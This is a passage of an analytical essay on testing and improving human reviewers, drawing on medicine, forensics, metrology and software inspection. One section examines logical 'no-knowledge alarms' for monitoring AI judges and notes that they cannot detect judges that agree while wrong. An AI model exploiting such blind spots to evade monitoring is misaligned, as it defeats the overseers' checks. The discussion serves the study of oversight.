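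Randomised trials are somewhat more favourable to double-checking. In an Australian hospital trial, Kruse and colleagues (1992) found about 3.0 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the drug and 2.1 when two did, so the second nurse prevented roughly one error per 1,200 doses. Amy Douglass and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), planted two errors in a simulated emergency. Of the nurses checking alone, 54% noticed that the drug was in the wrong vial and 9% noticed that the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 100% and 33% of those who double-checked. The trial had only 43 pairs of nurses, so the difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance, and two-thirds of those who double-checked still missed it.

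Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (2020). They rated three as good, and one of those found that double-checking significantly reduced errors. Only three of the 13 reported whether the checks were independent or primed, so hospitals have little evidence about this difference, which ought to matter most.

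### Relying on the other person

A second check can also change how the first person behaves. In interviews for *Double Checking Medicines* (2008), staff at a British hospital told Gerry Armitage that they deferred to senior colleagues, checked automatically, and felt less responsible because somebody else was checking too.

Psychologists call this last effect *diffusion of responsibility*. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% among students who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were.

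If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping and act independently, the chance that at least one helps is about 84% (1 − 0.69⁵). For two bystanders, who are each more likely to help, it is about 86%. The victim would be no better off with five bystanders than with one. Reviewing code is a duty rather than a sudden emergency, so the presence of others may matter much less there. But in the shop with 15% invisible defects, if knowing about each other made two reviewers each miss 61% of defects instead of 40%, the pair would do no better than one reviewer working alone.

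The political scientist Scott Sagan goes further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that extra guards can make a nuclear site less secure because they may leave the work to one another, and one of them may be the thief. If each guard has a 1% chance of being corrupt and a single corrupt guard is enough for a theft, five guards bring the risk to nearly 5%. Guards do sometimes betray the people they protect, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984. Whether this risk applies to the shop depends on what reviewers are allowed to do. A reviewer who can only block changes adds little of it, but one who can release changes alone is another person an attacker could bribe.

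Sagan also worries that people who feel safer take more risks. Hot gas had damaged a rubber seal on space shuttle flights before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, but managers were reassured by a second seal behind it. On the very cold morning of the *Challenger* launch, both seals failed. In the shop, programmers who know that two people will review their work may test it less themselves. Adding a similar second reviewer cuts the defective changes that get through from 4.0% of all changes to 2.2%, but this gain would disappear if the share of submitted changes that are defective rose from 10% to about 18%.

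This evidence does not show that redundancy usually does harm. Voting helped a great deal in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where each program ran the same way regardless of the others. People may make less effort when they know others are checking, so the benefit of adding reviewers depends partly on how much they know about the other checks.

### Choosing the second reviewer

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development* (1997), Adam Porter and colleagues randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers, drawn from a pool of 11 experienced developers, to inspect code for a commercial product. Team size had no significant effect on how well the teams detected defects, though some of the more elaborate arrangements took much longer. An experiment of this size could have missed a moderate benefit, and nobody knew how many defects the code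 contained. Still, if the reviewers had been anywhere near independent, a team of four should have found far more defects than a single reviewer.

In the shop's example where 15% of defects are invisible, a second similar reviewer reduces the miss rate by about 18 percentage points and a third by another five. The fourth and fifth together reduce it by only two more. If their false alarms are independent, five reviewers who can each block a change would also wrongly reject about 23% of sound changes. Two or three reviewers will often be enough, unless the manager can find someone who makes different mistakes.

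Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's formula to such people in 1989. If one reviewer comes from group A and the other from group B, then:

chance that both miss = (average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the same defects are hard for both groups. It is negative if defects that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than two independent reviewers would.

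Adding a reviewer who misses different defects can therefore help more than adding one who catches more defects overall. Two of the shop's engineers together miss 22.4% of defects, and a third engineer like them would reduce this to 17.2%. If the manager instead hired someone who catches only 30% of defects, half the engineers' rate, but who is as likely to catch the defects they can't see as any others, the three would miss about 70% of what the two engineers miss, or 15.6% of all defects. If he interviewed the candidates separately, he would choose the third engineer for the higher catch rate, without seeing how much the candidate's blind spots overlap with the team's.

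It is hard to know in advance which differences between reviewers will help. Knight and Leveson's programmers studied on opposite sides of the country and had very different amounts of experience, yet their programs failed on the same inputs. Differences in what reviewers know, or in the evidence they look at, seem more promising. Reviewers need not differ at all if their mistakes are mostly random. The examiners in Bradford Ulery's fingerprint study all did the same job, but having another examiner look at the same prints independently would have caught every wrong match and most of the wrong exclusions.

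The most useful second reviewer for errors that all the shop's engineers overlook might be an accountant who can't read the program but can compare customers' bank statements with the price list.

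## Can a reviewer be tested without a better reviewer?

The accountant with the price list can catch errors that every engineer misses, but only if they change what a customer pays. For other errors, the manager seems to need a better reviewer to mark his reviewers' work, and then somebody to vouch for that person. Toolmakers once had a similar problem. They could check whether a metal plate was flat by comparing it with a plate already known to be flat, but somebody had to make the first flat plate without one.

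The English toolmaker Joseph Whitworth explained how he made flat plates in an account reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*. He coated one plate with colouring matter, rubbed another over it, and scraped away the high spots that the colour revealed, until the two plates touched everywhere. Two plates can do this without being flat, because a slightly domed plate fits a slightly hollow one, so he took a third plate and kept scraping until every pair fitted. Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* notes that he was following Henry Maudslay, whose workshop he had once worked in.

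Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three plates above true flatness at one spot. Two plates fit if a bump in one meets an equally deep hollow in the other, so:

*a* = −*b*, *a* = −*c*, *b* = −*c*

The first two equations make *b* equal to *c*, and the third then makes *b* equal to −*b*. Only zero equals its own negative, so all three plates are flat.

This is slightly too simple, because turning a plate face down swaps its left and right sides. Jim Ash, in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, describes three identical saddle-shaped plates, each with two opposite corners high and the other two low, that fit in every pairing. If the toolmaker turns one plate by 90 degrees, high corners meet high corners and the fault shows. A wavier surface, with four high places and four low ones alternating around its centre, would pass this test, although Ash thinks only flat plates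 can. It would fail only after a turn of 45 degrees. So whether even this method detects a fault depends on which comparisons the toolmaker makes.

### Thermometers before temperature

The philosopher Hasok Chang describes a harder case in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometers that contained different liquids gave different readings. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, when a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol thermometer reads 44°C and a water thermometer 26°C, although all three match at the freezing and boiling points of water. One would already need to know the temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, which is the problem of the criterion again.

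In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault settled for testing whether thermometers of the same kind at least agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, one mercury thermometer showed 354°C and another, made with different glass, showed 360.5°C. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of one another even when he filled them with air at different densities. As Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, this showed only that the air thermometer was more consistent than the alternatives, not that it was correct.

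The test assumes little more than that a thing has only one temperature at a time. But it could have been inconclusive. A thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3°C at some temperatures, and if thermometers of that kind had agreed with each other as well as air thermometers did, the test would have given Regnault no reason to prefer air.

His apparatus contained mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited. He used them to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, which held so little air that the thermometers' errors hardly mattered. Chang calls this sort of progress *epistemic iteration*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. Scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which then corrects the first.

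The manager can borrow Regnault's test by giving the engineer the same change twice, several months apart, or by varying something that shouldn't matter, such as the author's name. If her verdict changes, she was wrong at least once, and the manager can tell this without knowing which verdict was wrong. Some of the code reviewers in the earlier experiments would have failed such a test, since they were less likely to find a bug when its file came last.

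Whitworth and Regnault could both see a mismatch without knowing the right answer, and could repeat their comparisons under different conditions as often as they liked. Whitworth could also usually detect a fault that two plates shared, because it kept them from fitting together. Two domed plates, for example, touch only in the middle. The manager lacks this advantage because reviewers with the same fault agree, so detecting a shared error takes something besides agreement. Thermometers are more like reviewers than plates in this respect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that measurements may agree because they share a bias.

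### Planting the errors

One solution is for the tester to put a seeded error in the work. The tester need not be a better reviewer than the person looking for it, because it is much easier to break a program in a known place than to find where somebody else has broken it. The experiments on code reviewers and journal referees used seeded errors, but many of their participants knew they were in a study. In a *blind proficiency test*, an organisation slips invented cases into ordinary work without telling the people who handle them.

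The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, has given its analysts disguised test cases since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Staff from a separate quality division buy blood with a known alcohol content, invent a driver with an online name generator, fill in the police forms and send the kit through the police property room. For fingerprint tests, staff volunteers leave their own prints, which are stored in the local database under false names. By the end of 2018 the laboratory had completed 901 such cases, and analysts had spotted only 51 as tests.

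Disguising the tests seems to matter. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on blind samples than on tests they knew about. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that the disguise is practical in Houston because case managers stand between the people requesting a test and the analysts, so an analyst can't simply ring the investigating officer.

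In one set of tests, fingerprint examiners received 376 prints in 144 invented cases. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), from CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, reports that they made no false matches but found no match for 41% of the prints, even though the person who left each one was in the database. This was mostly because the database search put the right person among its top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time. When the search did return the right person, the examiners wrongly dismissed that person only twice. A test of the examiners alone would have made the laboratory look far more reliable than it was.

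The laboratory's firearms examiners, who judge whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun, also made no definite mistakes. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report the results of 51 cases:

| | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 386 | 143 |
| Correct answer | 267 | 37 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "Inconclusive" | 119 (31%) | 106 (74%) |

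The laboratory counts "inconclusive" as satisfactory when the evidence justifies it, and it had chosen some of the items because they were hard to compare. That is reasonable, since an examiner who cannot tell should say so, but it leaves only 37 definite answers about bullets or cases from different guns. Even if examiners had an 8% chance of declaring a false match each time they reached a conclusion, they would make no false matches in 37 conclusions about 5% of the time. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although several could come from one case. Two examiners also had to agree on each result, so the figures describe pairs of examiners, not individuals.

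The shop would also need many planted errors. If the engineer finds 12 out of 20, her catch rate for errors like these could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If she finds 120 out of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%.

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed using planted errors to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose the engineer finds 12 of the 20 planted errors and 30 natural ones. If she catches 60% of both kinds, there were 50 natural errors and 20 are left. But if the natural errors are harder to find and she catches only 40% of them, there were 75, of which 45 are left. She would find the same number of each kind in both cases, so the manager couldn't tell which was true.

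Whoever plants the errors must also make sure that none reaches customers and that the reviewers have agreed to such tests in principle. In 2021 a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed changes without warning anyone.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, *capture-recapture*, can estimate the number of errors without anyone planting them.

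Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors in a program and reviewer B, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on A's list. B found 10 of A's 20, which suggests that B catches half of all errors. If B's 15 errors are half of the total, there are 30:

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain unfound. The same reasoning gives A a catch rate of 10/15, or 67%, so the manager has estimated both reviewers' catch rates without a better reviewer.

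The estimate is sensitive to luck. If the two lists had shared eight errors instead of ten, the estimate of remaining errors would have been 10.5, about twice as high. Someone also has to remove the false alarms and decide when two reports describe the same error, although this is usually easier than finding the errors.

A more serious problem is that some errors are easy for both reviewers. Suppose the program really contains 60 errors, and the reviewers work independently within each of two groups:

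| | Errors | A finds | B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 9.6 |
| Hard | 40 | 4 (10%) | 3 (7.5%) | 0.3 |
| All | 60 | 20 | 15 | 9.9 |

The manager sees almost the same counts as before, so he again concludes that about five errors remain. There are 35. Most of the overlap comes from the easy errors, which makes the reviewers look better than they are at finding the hard ones.

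The covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula for pairs of reviewers measures this effect. If the true number of errors is *N* and the reviewers' average catch rates are *a* and *b*, the estimate comes out at roughly:

*N* × *ab* / (*ab* + covariance)

Here *ab* is 0.083 and the covariance is 0.082, so the estimate is about half the true number. If the two reviewers tended to find different errors, the covariance would be negative and the estimate would be too high. When both reviewers tend to find the same errors easy, capture-recapture is therefore a better guide to the minimum number of errors the program is likely to contain than to the maximum.

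### Scoring three reviewers without the answers

Capture-recapture uses lists of errors. If reviewers instead give a verdict on each of many changes, statisticians can estimate how accurate the reviewers are from their patterns of agreement. The methods for doing this are called *latent-class models* because nobody directly observes which class, sound or defective, a change belongs to.

In the simplest version, each reviewer has a fixed chance *p* of being right about any change, and their mistakes are independent. Let *e* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who tosses a coin. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives:

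2 × (share of changes on which reviewers 1 and 2 agree) − 1 = *e*₁*e*₂

Call this quantity *g*₁₂. With two reviewers there is one equation and two unknowns. If they agree on 74% of changes, they might be right 90% and 80% of the time, but they might also be right 100% and 74% of the time. A third reviewer adds two more equations, and then:

*e*₁² = *g*₁₂ × *g*₁₃ / *g*₂₃

Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of changes, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then *e*₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so *e*₁ is 0.8 and reviewer 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for reviewer 2 and 70% for reviewer 3, but it needs at least three reviewers, just as Whitworth's method needed three plates.

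But 0.64 also has a negative square root. Three reviewers who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often, so the manager has to assume his reviewers are mostly better than chance. That assumption is usually safe for a mixed set of changes, but not for every kind of defect. If a batch contained many flaws like the negative holiday, which most reviewers missed, the calculation could easily classify the defective changes as sound and underestimate the accuracy of the few reviewers who objected to them.

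Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, credits Philip Dawid and Allan Skene with being the first to address, in 1979, how to grade doctors without knowing the right answers about their cases. Their model gives each doctor separate error rates for each kind of case. The calculation starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority's verdicts, and uses it to score the doctors. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the doctors who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

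In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two diagnostic tests can be enough to estimate the error rates of both, if doctors use them on two groups of patients with different rates of disease. Each group yields three independent numbers, because there are four possible pairs of results and their shares add up to 100%. The two groups together give six numbers for six unknowns: each test's catch rate and false alarm rate, and the share of each group that has the disease.

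The shop could try this with changes from its own programmers and from a less careful contractor. But the method assumes a reviewer catches the same share of errors in both groups, and people tend to miss a larger share when errors are rare, as the radiologists did in routine screening.

Shared mistakes distort the estimates more. Suppose three reviewers all get the same fifth of the changes wrong, and each is independently right about 90% of the rest, so each is right 72% of the time overall. Any two of them agree on 85.6% of changes, and from that the formula gives each an accuracy of about 92%. Without the shared mistakes, it would have given 90%. The shared mistakes raise the estimate because the formula counts every agreement as evidence of accuracy. Some later models allow for dependence between judges, but their users have to assume what form it takes.

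### An alarm without an answer key

Corrada-Emmanuel wants to monitor AI systems that grade the work of other AI systems, where checking the graders with more graders leads to a regress. He avoids the assumption of independence by seeking only conclusions that follow logically from the graders' disagreements.

Suppose two judges disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no items. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 30, and both can be right on the other 70. Together they have at most 170 correct answers (2 × 70 + 30), so at least one judge is right on no more than 85. If the manager requires both to be right on at least 90, the 30 disagreements are enough to trigger an alarm that at least one has failed. This works without an answer key, even if the judges copied each other.

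Corrada-Emmanuel tries the method on 25 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 and a panel of the researchers who built the test had each marked every pair as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. He calculates that at least one of the two graders must have been right on at most about 46% of the pairs in one of these three categories. This seems to be a mistake. The panel chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. If the correct totals were 6, 15 and 4, both graders could have been right on at least two-thirds of the pairs in every category.

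The method does support an alarm for any requirement stricter than two-thirds. GPT-4 chose the first answer only 4 times, so if it was right on more than two-thirds of the pairs where the first answer won, there were at most 5 such pairs. By the same reasoning, there were at most 14 wins for the second answer and 4 ties. These limits add up to 23 pairs, but there were 25, so GPT-4 can't have met the requirement for all three outcomes.

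Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) says that these alarms produce no false positives. That is true of the logic, but a manager who had required 50% in every category would have received an alarm that the logic did not justify. The program that runs the alarm is part of the trusted base, so somebody has to check it.

The alarm can't show which judge has failed. It also depends on every item having a right answer, which is doubtful for chatbot replies, since the human experts in the full dataset agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. And as Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges, it can never detect that judges are wrong when they agree. Two engineers who approve every change unread will never set it off. If 10% of the changes are defective, each engineer is right 90% of the time but catches none of the defects.

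### Errors that leave no trace

The manager can therefore learn a lot about his engineer without finding a better reviewer. Repeated reviews measure how much her verdicts vary at random. Planted errors measure her catch rate for every kind of error that somebody has thought to plant, including kinds that all the reviewers miss. Comparing her with her colleagues reveals errors that they catch and she misses.

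None of this measures the errors that every reviewer misses and nobody has thought to plant. Suppose two shops have the same reviewers, but one shop's program contains no such errors and the other's contains a thousand. The reviewers in both shops would find the same errors, score the same on planted ones and agree with each other equally often, so no calculation from these results can distinguish the two shops.

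The difference may show up later, when customers complain or the accountant looks at their bank statements. Suppose these reveal ten errors in changes the reviewers approved last year, including three of a kind nobody had thought to plant. The manager then has a rough idea of how much his tests leave out, at least among errors that affect customers' bills, and he can plant errors like those three next month. If no later event reveals the right answer, it is hard to see how anyone could measure human error. Wei Dai has raised this difficulty in discussions of AI safety.

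## Which working practices make human checking more dependable?

The manager can now estimate how often his engineer misses errors, but he also wants her to miss fewer. He could hire someone better, or he could change how the work is set up. Hume observed that merchants seldom rely on the certainty of arithmetic. They rely instead on the "artificial structure of the accompts", which makes the result more trustworthy than the accountant's skill and experience alone would.

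He presumably had double-entry bookkeeping in mind, which Italian merchants were using by about 1300. The bookkeeper records every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another. When the shop pays £540 for stock, she debits the stock account and credits the cash account with £540 each. At the end of the month she adds up all the debits and all the credits. If she wrote £450 in one place by mistake, the totals differ by £90, so she knows that something is wrong, though not where. The size of the gap gives her a clue. Swapping two adjacent digits *a* and *b* changes a number by a multiple of nine, because:

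(10*a* + *b*) − (10*b* + *a*) = 9(*a* − *b*)

If the gap is divisible by nine, she looks for swapped digits first.

This procedure exposes such a slip no matter who makes it, and nobody needs to be better at arithmetic than the bookkeeper. But the totals still agree if she leaves out a transaction, books it to the wrong account, or copies the wrong figure from the invoice into both places. They also agree if somebody is lying. In 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, which double entry could not reveal. A manager choosing a working practice therefore needs to know which failure it addresses, as well as whether it works.

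### Fagan's inspections

Reviewers often skim, tire, or forget to look for whole classes of error. Michael Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a procedure he developed at IBM to prevent this. An inspection team has about four members: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. Working alone, each member first studies the material and a list of the errors found most often in recent inspections. At the meeting, one of them paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. The moderator records each error and stops anyone who starts discussing how to fix it, because Fagan thought a team works best with one objective at a time.

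The programmer then corrects the errors, and the moderator confirms that each one is resolved. If the corrections changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Meetings last two hours at most, because Fagan found that teams detect fewer errors after that. He also insisted that managers never use the results to appraise programmers, who would otherwise have a reason to dispute errors or be lenient with one another.

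Inspections of a program at the insurance company Aetna found 38 errors per thousand lines. Programmers' own tests found another eight, and nobody found any more in acceptance testing or six months of use, so inspections caught 82% of the known errors. On part of an IBM operating system, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. Both figures are probably too high because they leave out errors that nobody found, and Fagan warned that his data were not representative. In one comparison, inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed in a "walk-through", a looser meeting led by the code's author.

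Communications of the ACM reports that several later studies found the meeting unnecessary or probably unnecessary, and that meetings slow projects by an average of two weeks. It also reports that reviewers who looked for particular classes of error found more errors than those who used Fagan's method. In the experiments on security flaws in code, people also did better when they knew what to look for. The shop could probably skip the meeting and still benefit from the preparation, the lists of common errors and the follow-up.

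### Asking how an error got through

The programmers who wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software, first at IBM and later at Lockheed Martin, also held inspections, and they used the results to change how they worked. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes their database of every error made in almost 20 years, with notes on how each one had entered the program and slipped past the checks. When a check missed an error, the group avoided blaming individuals and asked what was wrong with the check, and might add a question to a checklist.

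When the group found an error, it also looked for similar ones. After a rounding mistake stopped the Shuttle's robot arm during crew training, the programmers searched the rest of the code for the same pattern and found it in eight places. Seven were harmless, but the eighth could have interrupted communication with the ground. The group also used models to predict how many errors each new version should contain, and kept looking if it found fewer. This seems a sensible defence against the tendency to search less hard when errors are rare.

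Fishman calls the Shuttle software "bug-free" but also reports 17 errors in its last 11 versions, each about 420,000 lines long, compared with 5,000 for comparable commercial programs. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) counts 16 errors in versions released since 1981 that could have destroyed a Shuttle or killed its crew. Eight of these were in software that flew, but none occurred in flight. Another 12 errors did occur in flight, and three of those threatened the mission. Nancy Leveson, the computer scientist who chaired the assessment committee, still cites the software as proof that unreliable software is not technically inevitable (Leveson, 2020).

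But it is hard to tell which part of the process was responsible. The group also had very experienced staff, 40,000 pages of specifications and a large budget. NASA spent well over $100 million a year on flight software with about 590,000 lines of code, or at least $170 per line per year.

The process was also much better at finding departures from the specification than at finding mistakes in it. In May 1992 the crew of *Endeavour* was trying to reach a stranded satellite when the program that calculated the rendezvous failed to settle on an answer, because it compared numbers stored at two different levels of precision. Controllers sent up a suitable value and narrowly saved the mission. An IBM manager correctly said that the software had been properly coded, since the requirements had specified the precision. The National Research Council found that inspectors mainly compared each description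 of the program with the next, more detailed one. They rarely asked whether the requirements suited the hardware, and paid little attention to unusual situations such as several failures at once.

### Separate verifiers

A team with its own view of the whole system might ask questions that the developers missed. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* distinguishes three kinds of independence. Verifiers have technical independence if they took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They have managerial independence if they decide what to examine and how, and answer to an organisation outside the one developing the software. They have financial independence if somebody outside the development programme controls their budget. These arrangements guard against shared assumptions and pressure to agree.

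NASA hired Intermetrics in 1988, after the *Challenger* accident, to independently check the Space Shuttle's flight software. Four years later, NASA planned to save $3.2 million a year by ending the contract. The National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992) advised against it. Intermetrics had written or prompted 37 error reports, 12 of which described errors that could have destroyed a Shuttle or killed its crew. One of the errors could have shut down all the main engines. The developers' own very thorough checks had missed these errors, though some might have been found later anyway.

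Intermetrics was only partly independent, because the Shuttle programme controlled its budget and the scope of its work. It had found over 3,400 places in the main flight software that mixed levels of precision. But to save money, the programme limited the detailed analysis to functions it considered critical to safety, which did not include the rendezvous calculation. The National Research Council thought a complete analysis might well have revealed the *Endeavour* error.

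However, the US Air Force told the committee that the further verifiers are from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings take to reach the people who need them. There is also little controlled evidence that separate teams help. In the NASA-funded study *Adding Value to the Software Development Process*, two groups built a system from the same requirements, and only one had separate verifiers. That group found errors earlier, fixed them faster and produced a more robust system, but with only one group in each condition, differences between the people may explain the results. NASA's rule *SWE-141* now requires separate verification for its most important projects.

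In the shop, the accountant who compares bank statements with the price list would be more independent if she reported to the owner, because the head of engineering then couldn't tell her to leave some statements out.

### Hiding what the examiner shouldn't know

A separate examiner can still be influenced by irrelevant facts, such as a suspect's confession. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used the case in an experiment published in 2006. They gave five experienced examiners a pair of prints each and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. Each examiner was actually looking at a pair they had declared a match in real casework about five years earlier. Three now said the prints did not match, one couldn't decide, and one repeated the original verdict.

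Five people is a tiny sample, and examiners sometimes change their minds without being misled. But if each had a 10% chance of doing so, as in Bradford Ulery's retests, at least four of the five would change their minds in only about one in 2,000 such experiments.

In one rape case, the original DNA analysts had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded. Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) later showed the same evidence to 17 analysts at another laboratory who knew nothing about the case. Only one agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive. Nobody knows which conclusion was correct, and the two laboratories may have followed different standards, so knowledge of the case may not explain all of the disagreement.

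Some laboratories therefore withhold such information from examiners, or have them record the features of a crime-scene print before they see the suspect's. This can't help an examiner who lacks skill, and the evidence that context changes verdicts is stronger than the evidence that these rules reduce laboratories' mistakes. But the practice takes little effort, and the shop could copy it by having each reviewer record a verdict before reading a colleague's comments.

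### Surgical checklists

Surgical teams usually know what to do but occasionally forget a step. With the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, the team goes through 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, at set points in an operation. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tried it in eight hospitals in eight countries. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* reports that complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* reports that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The study compared patients before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist and had no control hospitals, so other improvements may have contributed.

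When Ontario told its hospitals to use surgical checklists, David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 100,000 procedures before the change with a similar number after it, at 101 hospitals. Their *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) reports that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The change in the odds of death could plausibly have been anywhere from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. There may have been a modest benefit, but it was much smaller than the near-halving of deaths in the earlier trial.

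Ontario's patients were already less likely to die than those in the earlier trial, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Many teams may also have filled in the checklist without following it. In an editorial, the surgeon and safety researcher Lucian Leape considered the hospitals' reports of full compliance unlikely (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*). A Norwegian trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical specialties adopted the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found mixed results. Checklists probably help when teams use them seriously, but requiring checklists doesn't ensure that teams will.

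### Reporting near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early because they misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no national system for telling other airlines.

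The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names and warns the industry about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

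No trial has tested whether the system prevents accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning equipment have also improved. The reports don't show how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to send them, but they can reveal kinds of mistake nobody had thought to look for. The shop's manager could use such reports from his engineers to choose which errors to plant, as long as admitting a mistake didn't cost anyone a bonus.

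### Certifying the person

Licensing is meant to make checkers trustworthy before they start work. Doctors, and engineers in many places, must complete approved training and pass examinations, which screens out people who lack basic knowledge. Regulators can also withdraw a licence for misconduct, which gives those who pass a reason to avoid it.

There is some evidence that medical licensing examinations measure something useful. John Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied heart patients in Pennsylvania whose doctors had trained abroad. Doctors' scores on one part of the American licensing examination predicted whether their patients survived, and a typical gap between scores (one standard deviation) corresponded to about a 4% difference in the risk of death. But all these doctors were licensed, so patients could not have detected this difference by checking only whether their doctor had a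 licence.

Stricter licensing may do little to make checking more dependable. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits from different states and found that tougher licensing of dentists raised prices without improving dental health. The shop's manager could hardly insist on a licence anyway, because American licensing authorities introduced an examination for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Even a licensed engineer's catch rate would be unknown unless the examination had tested her on finding errors in somebody else's code.

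The US military's Personnel Reliability Program certifies people who work with nuclear weapons. It screens them for drug and alcohol abuse, serious mental or physical illness, criminal behaviour, negligence and other signs of untrustworthiness. Supervisors and colleagues must report worrying changes. In some years the programme has removed thousands of people.

Nobody seems to have published evidence that the screening programme predicts who would misuse a weapon, and such evidence would be very hard to get. Suppose 10 people in 100,000 would do so, and the screening catches nine of them while wrongly removing 3% of the others. It would remove about 3,009 people, 3,000 of them harmless. Since none of them would work with the weapons again, nobody could find out which nine were dangerous. The programme may still be worthwhile, because wrongly reassigning somebody does far less harm than a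 stolen warhead.

In addition to the screening, the military has a *two-person rule*, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. Two authorised people must be present, each able to recognise an improper act by the other. If one person in 10,000 would misuse a weapon, only one random pair in 100 million would consist of two such people. The rule is weaker against two people who plan the crime together. Under the rule, one honest person should be enough to stop the other, unlike with Scott Sagan's extra guards, any one of whom could be the thief.

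Neither measure guarantees that people pay attention. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing from storage. Several people in turn had failed to make the required checks. Their certification had given good reason to think they wouldn't steal a warhead, but much less reason to think they would check whether a missile carried one.

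### Are some accidents unavoidable?

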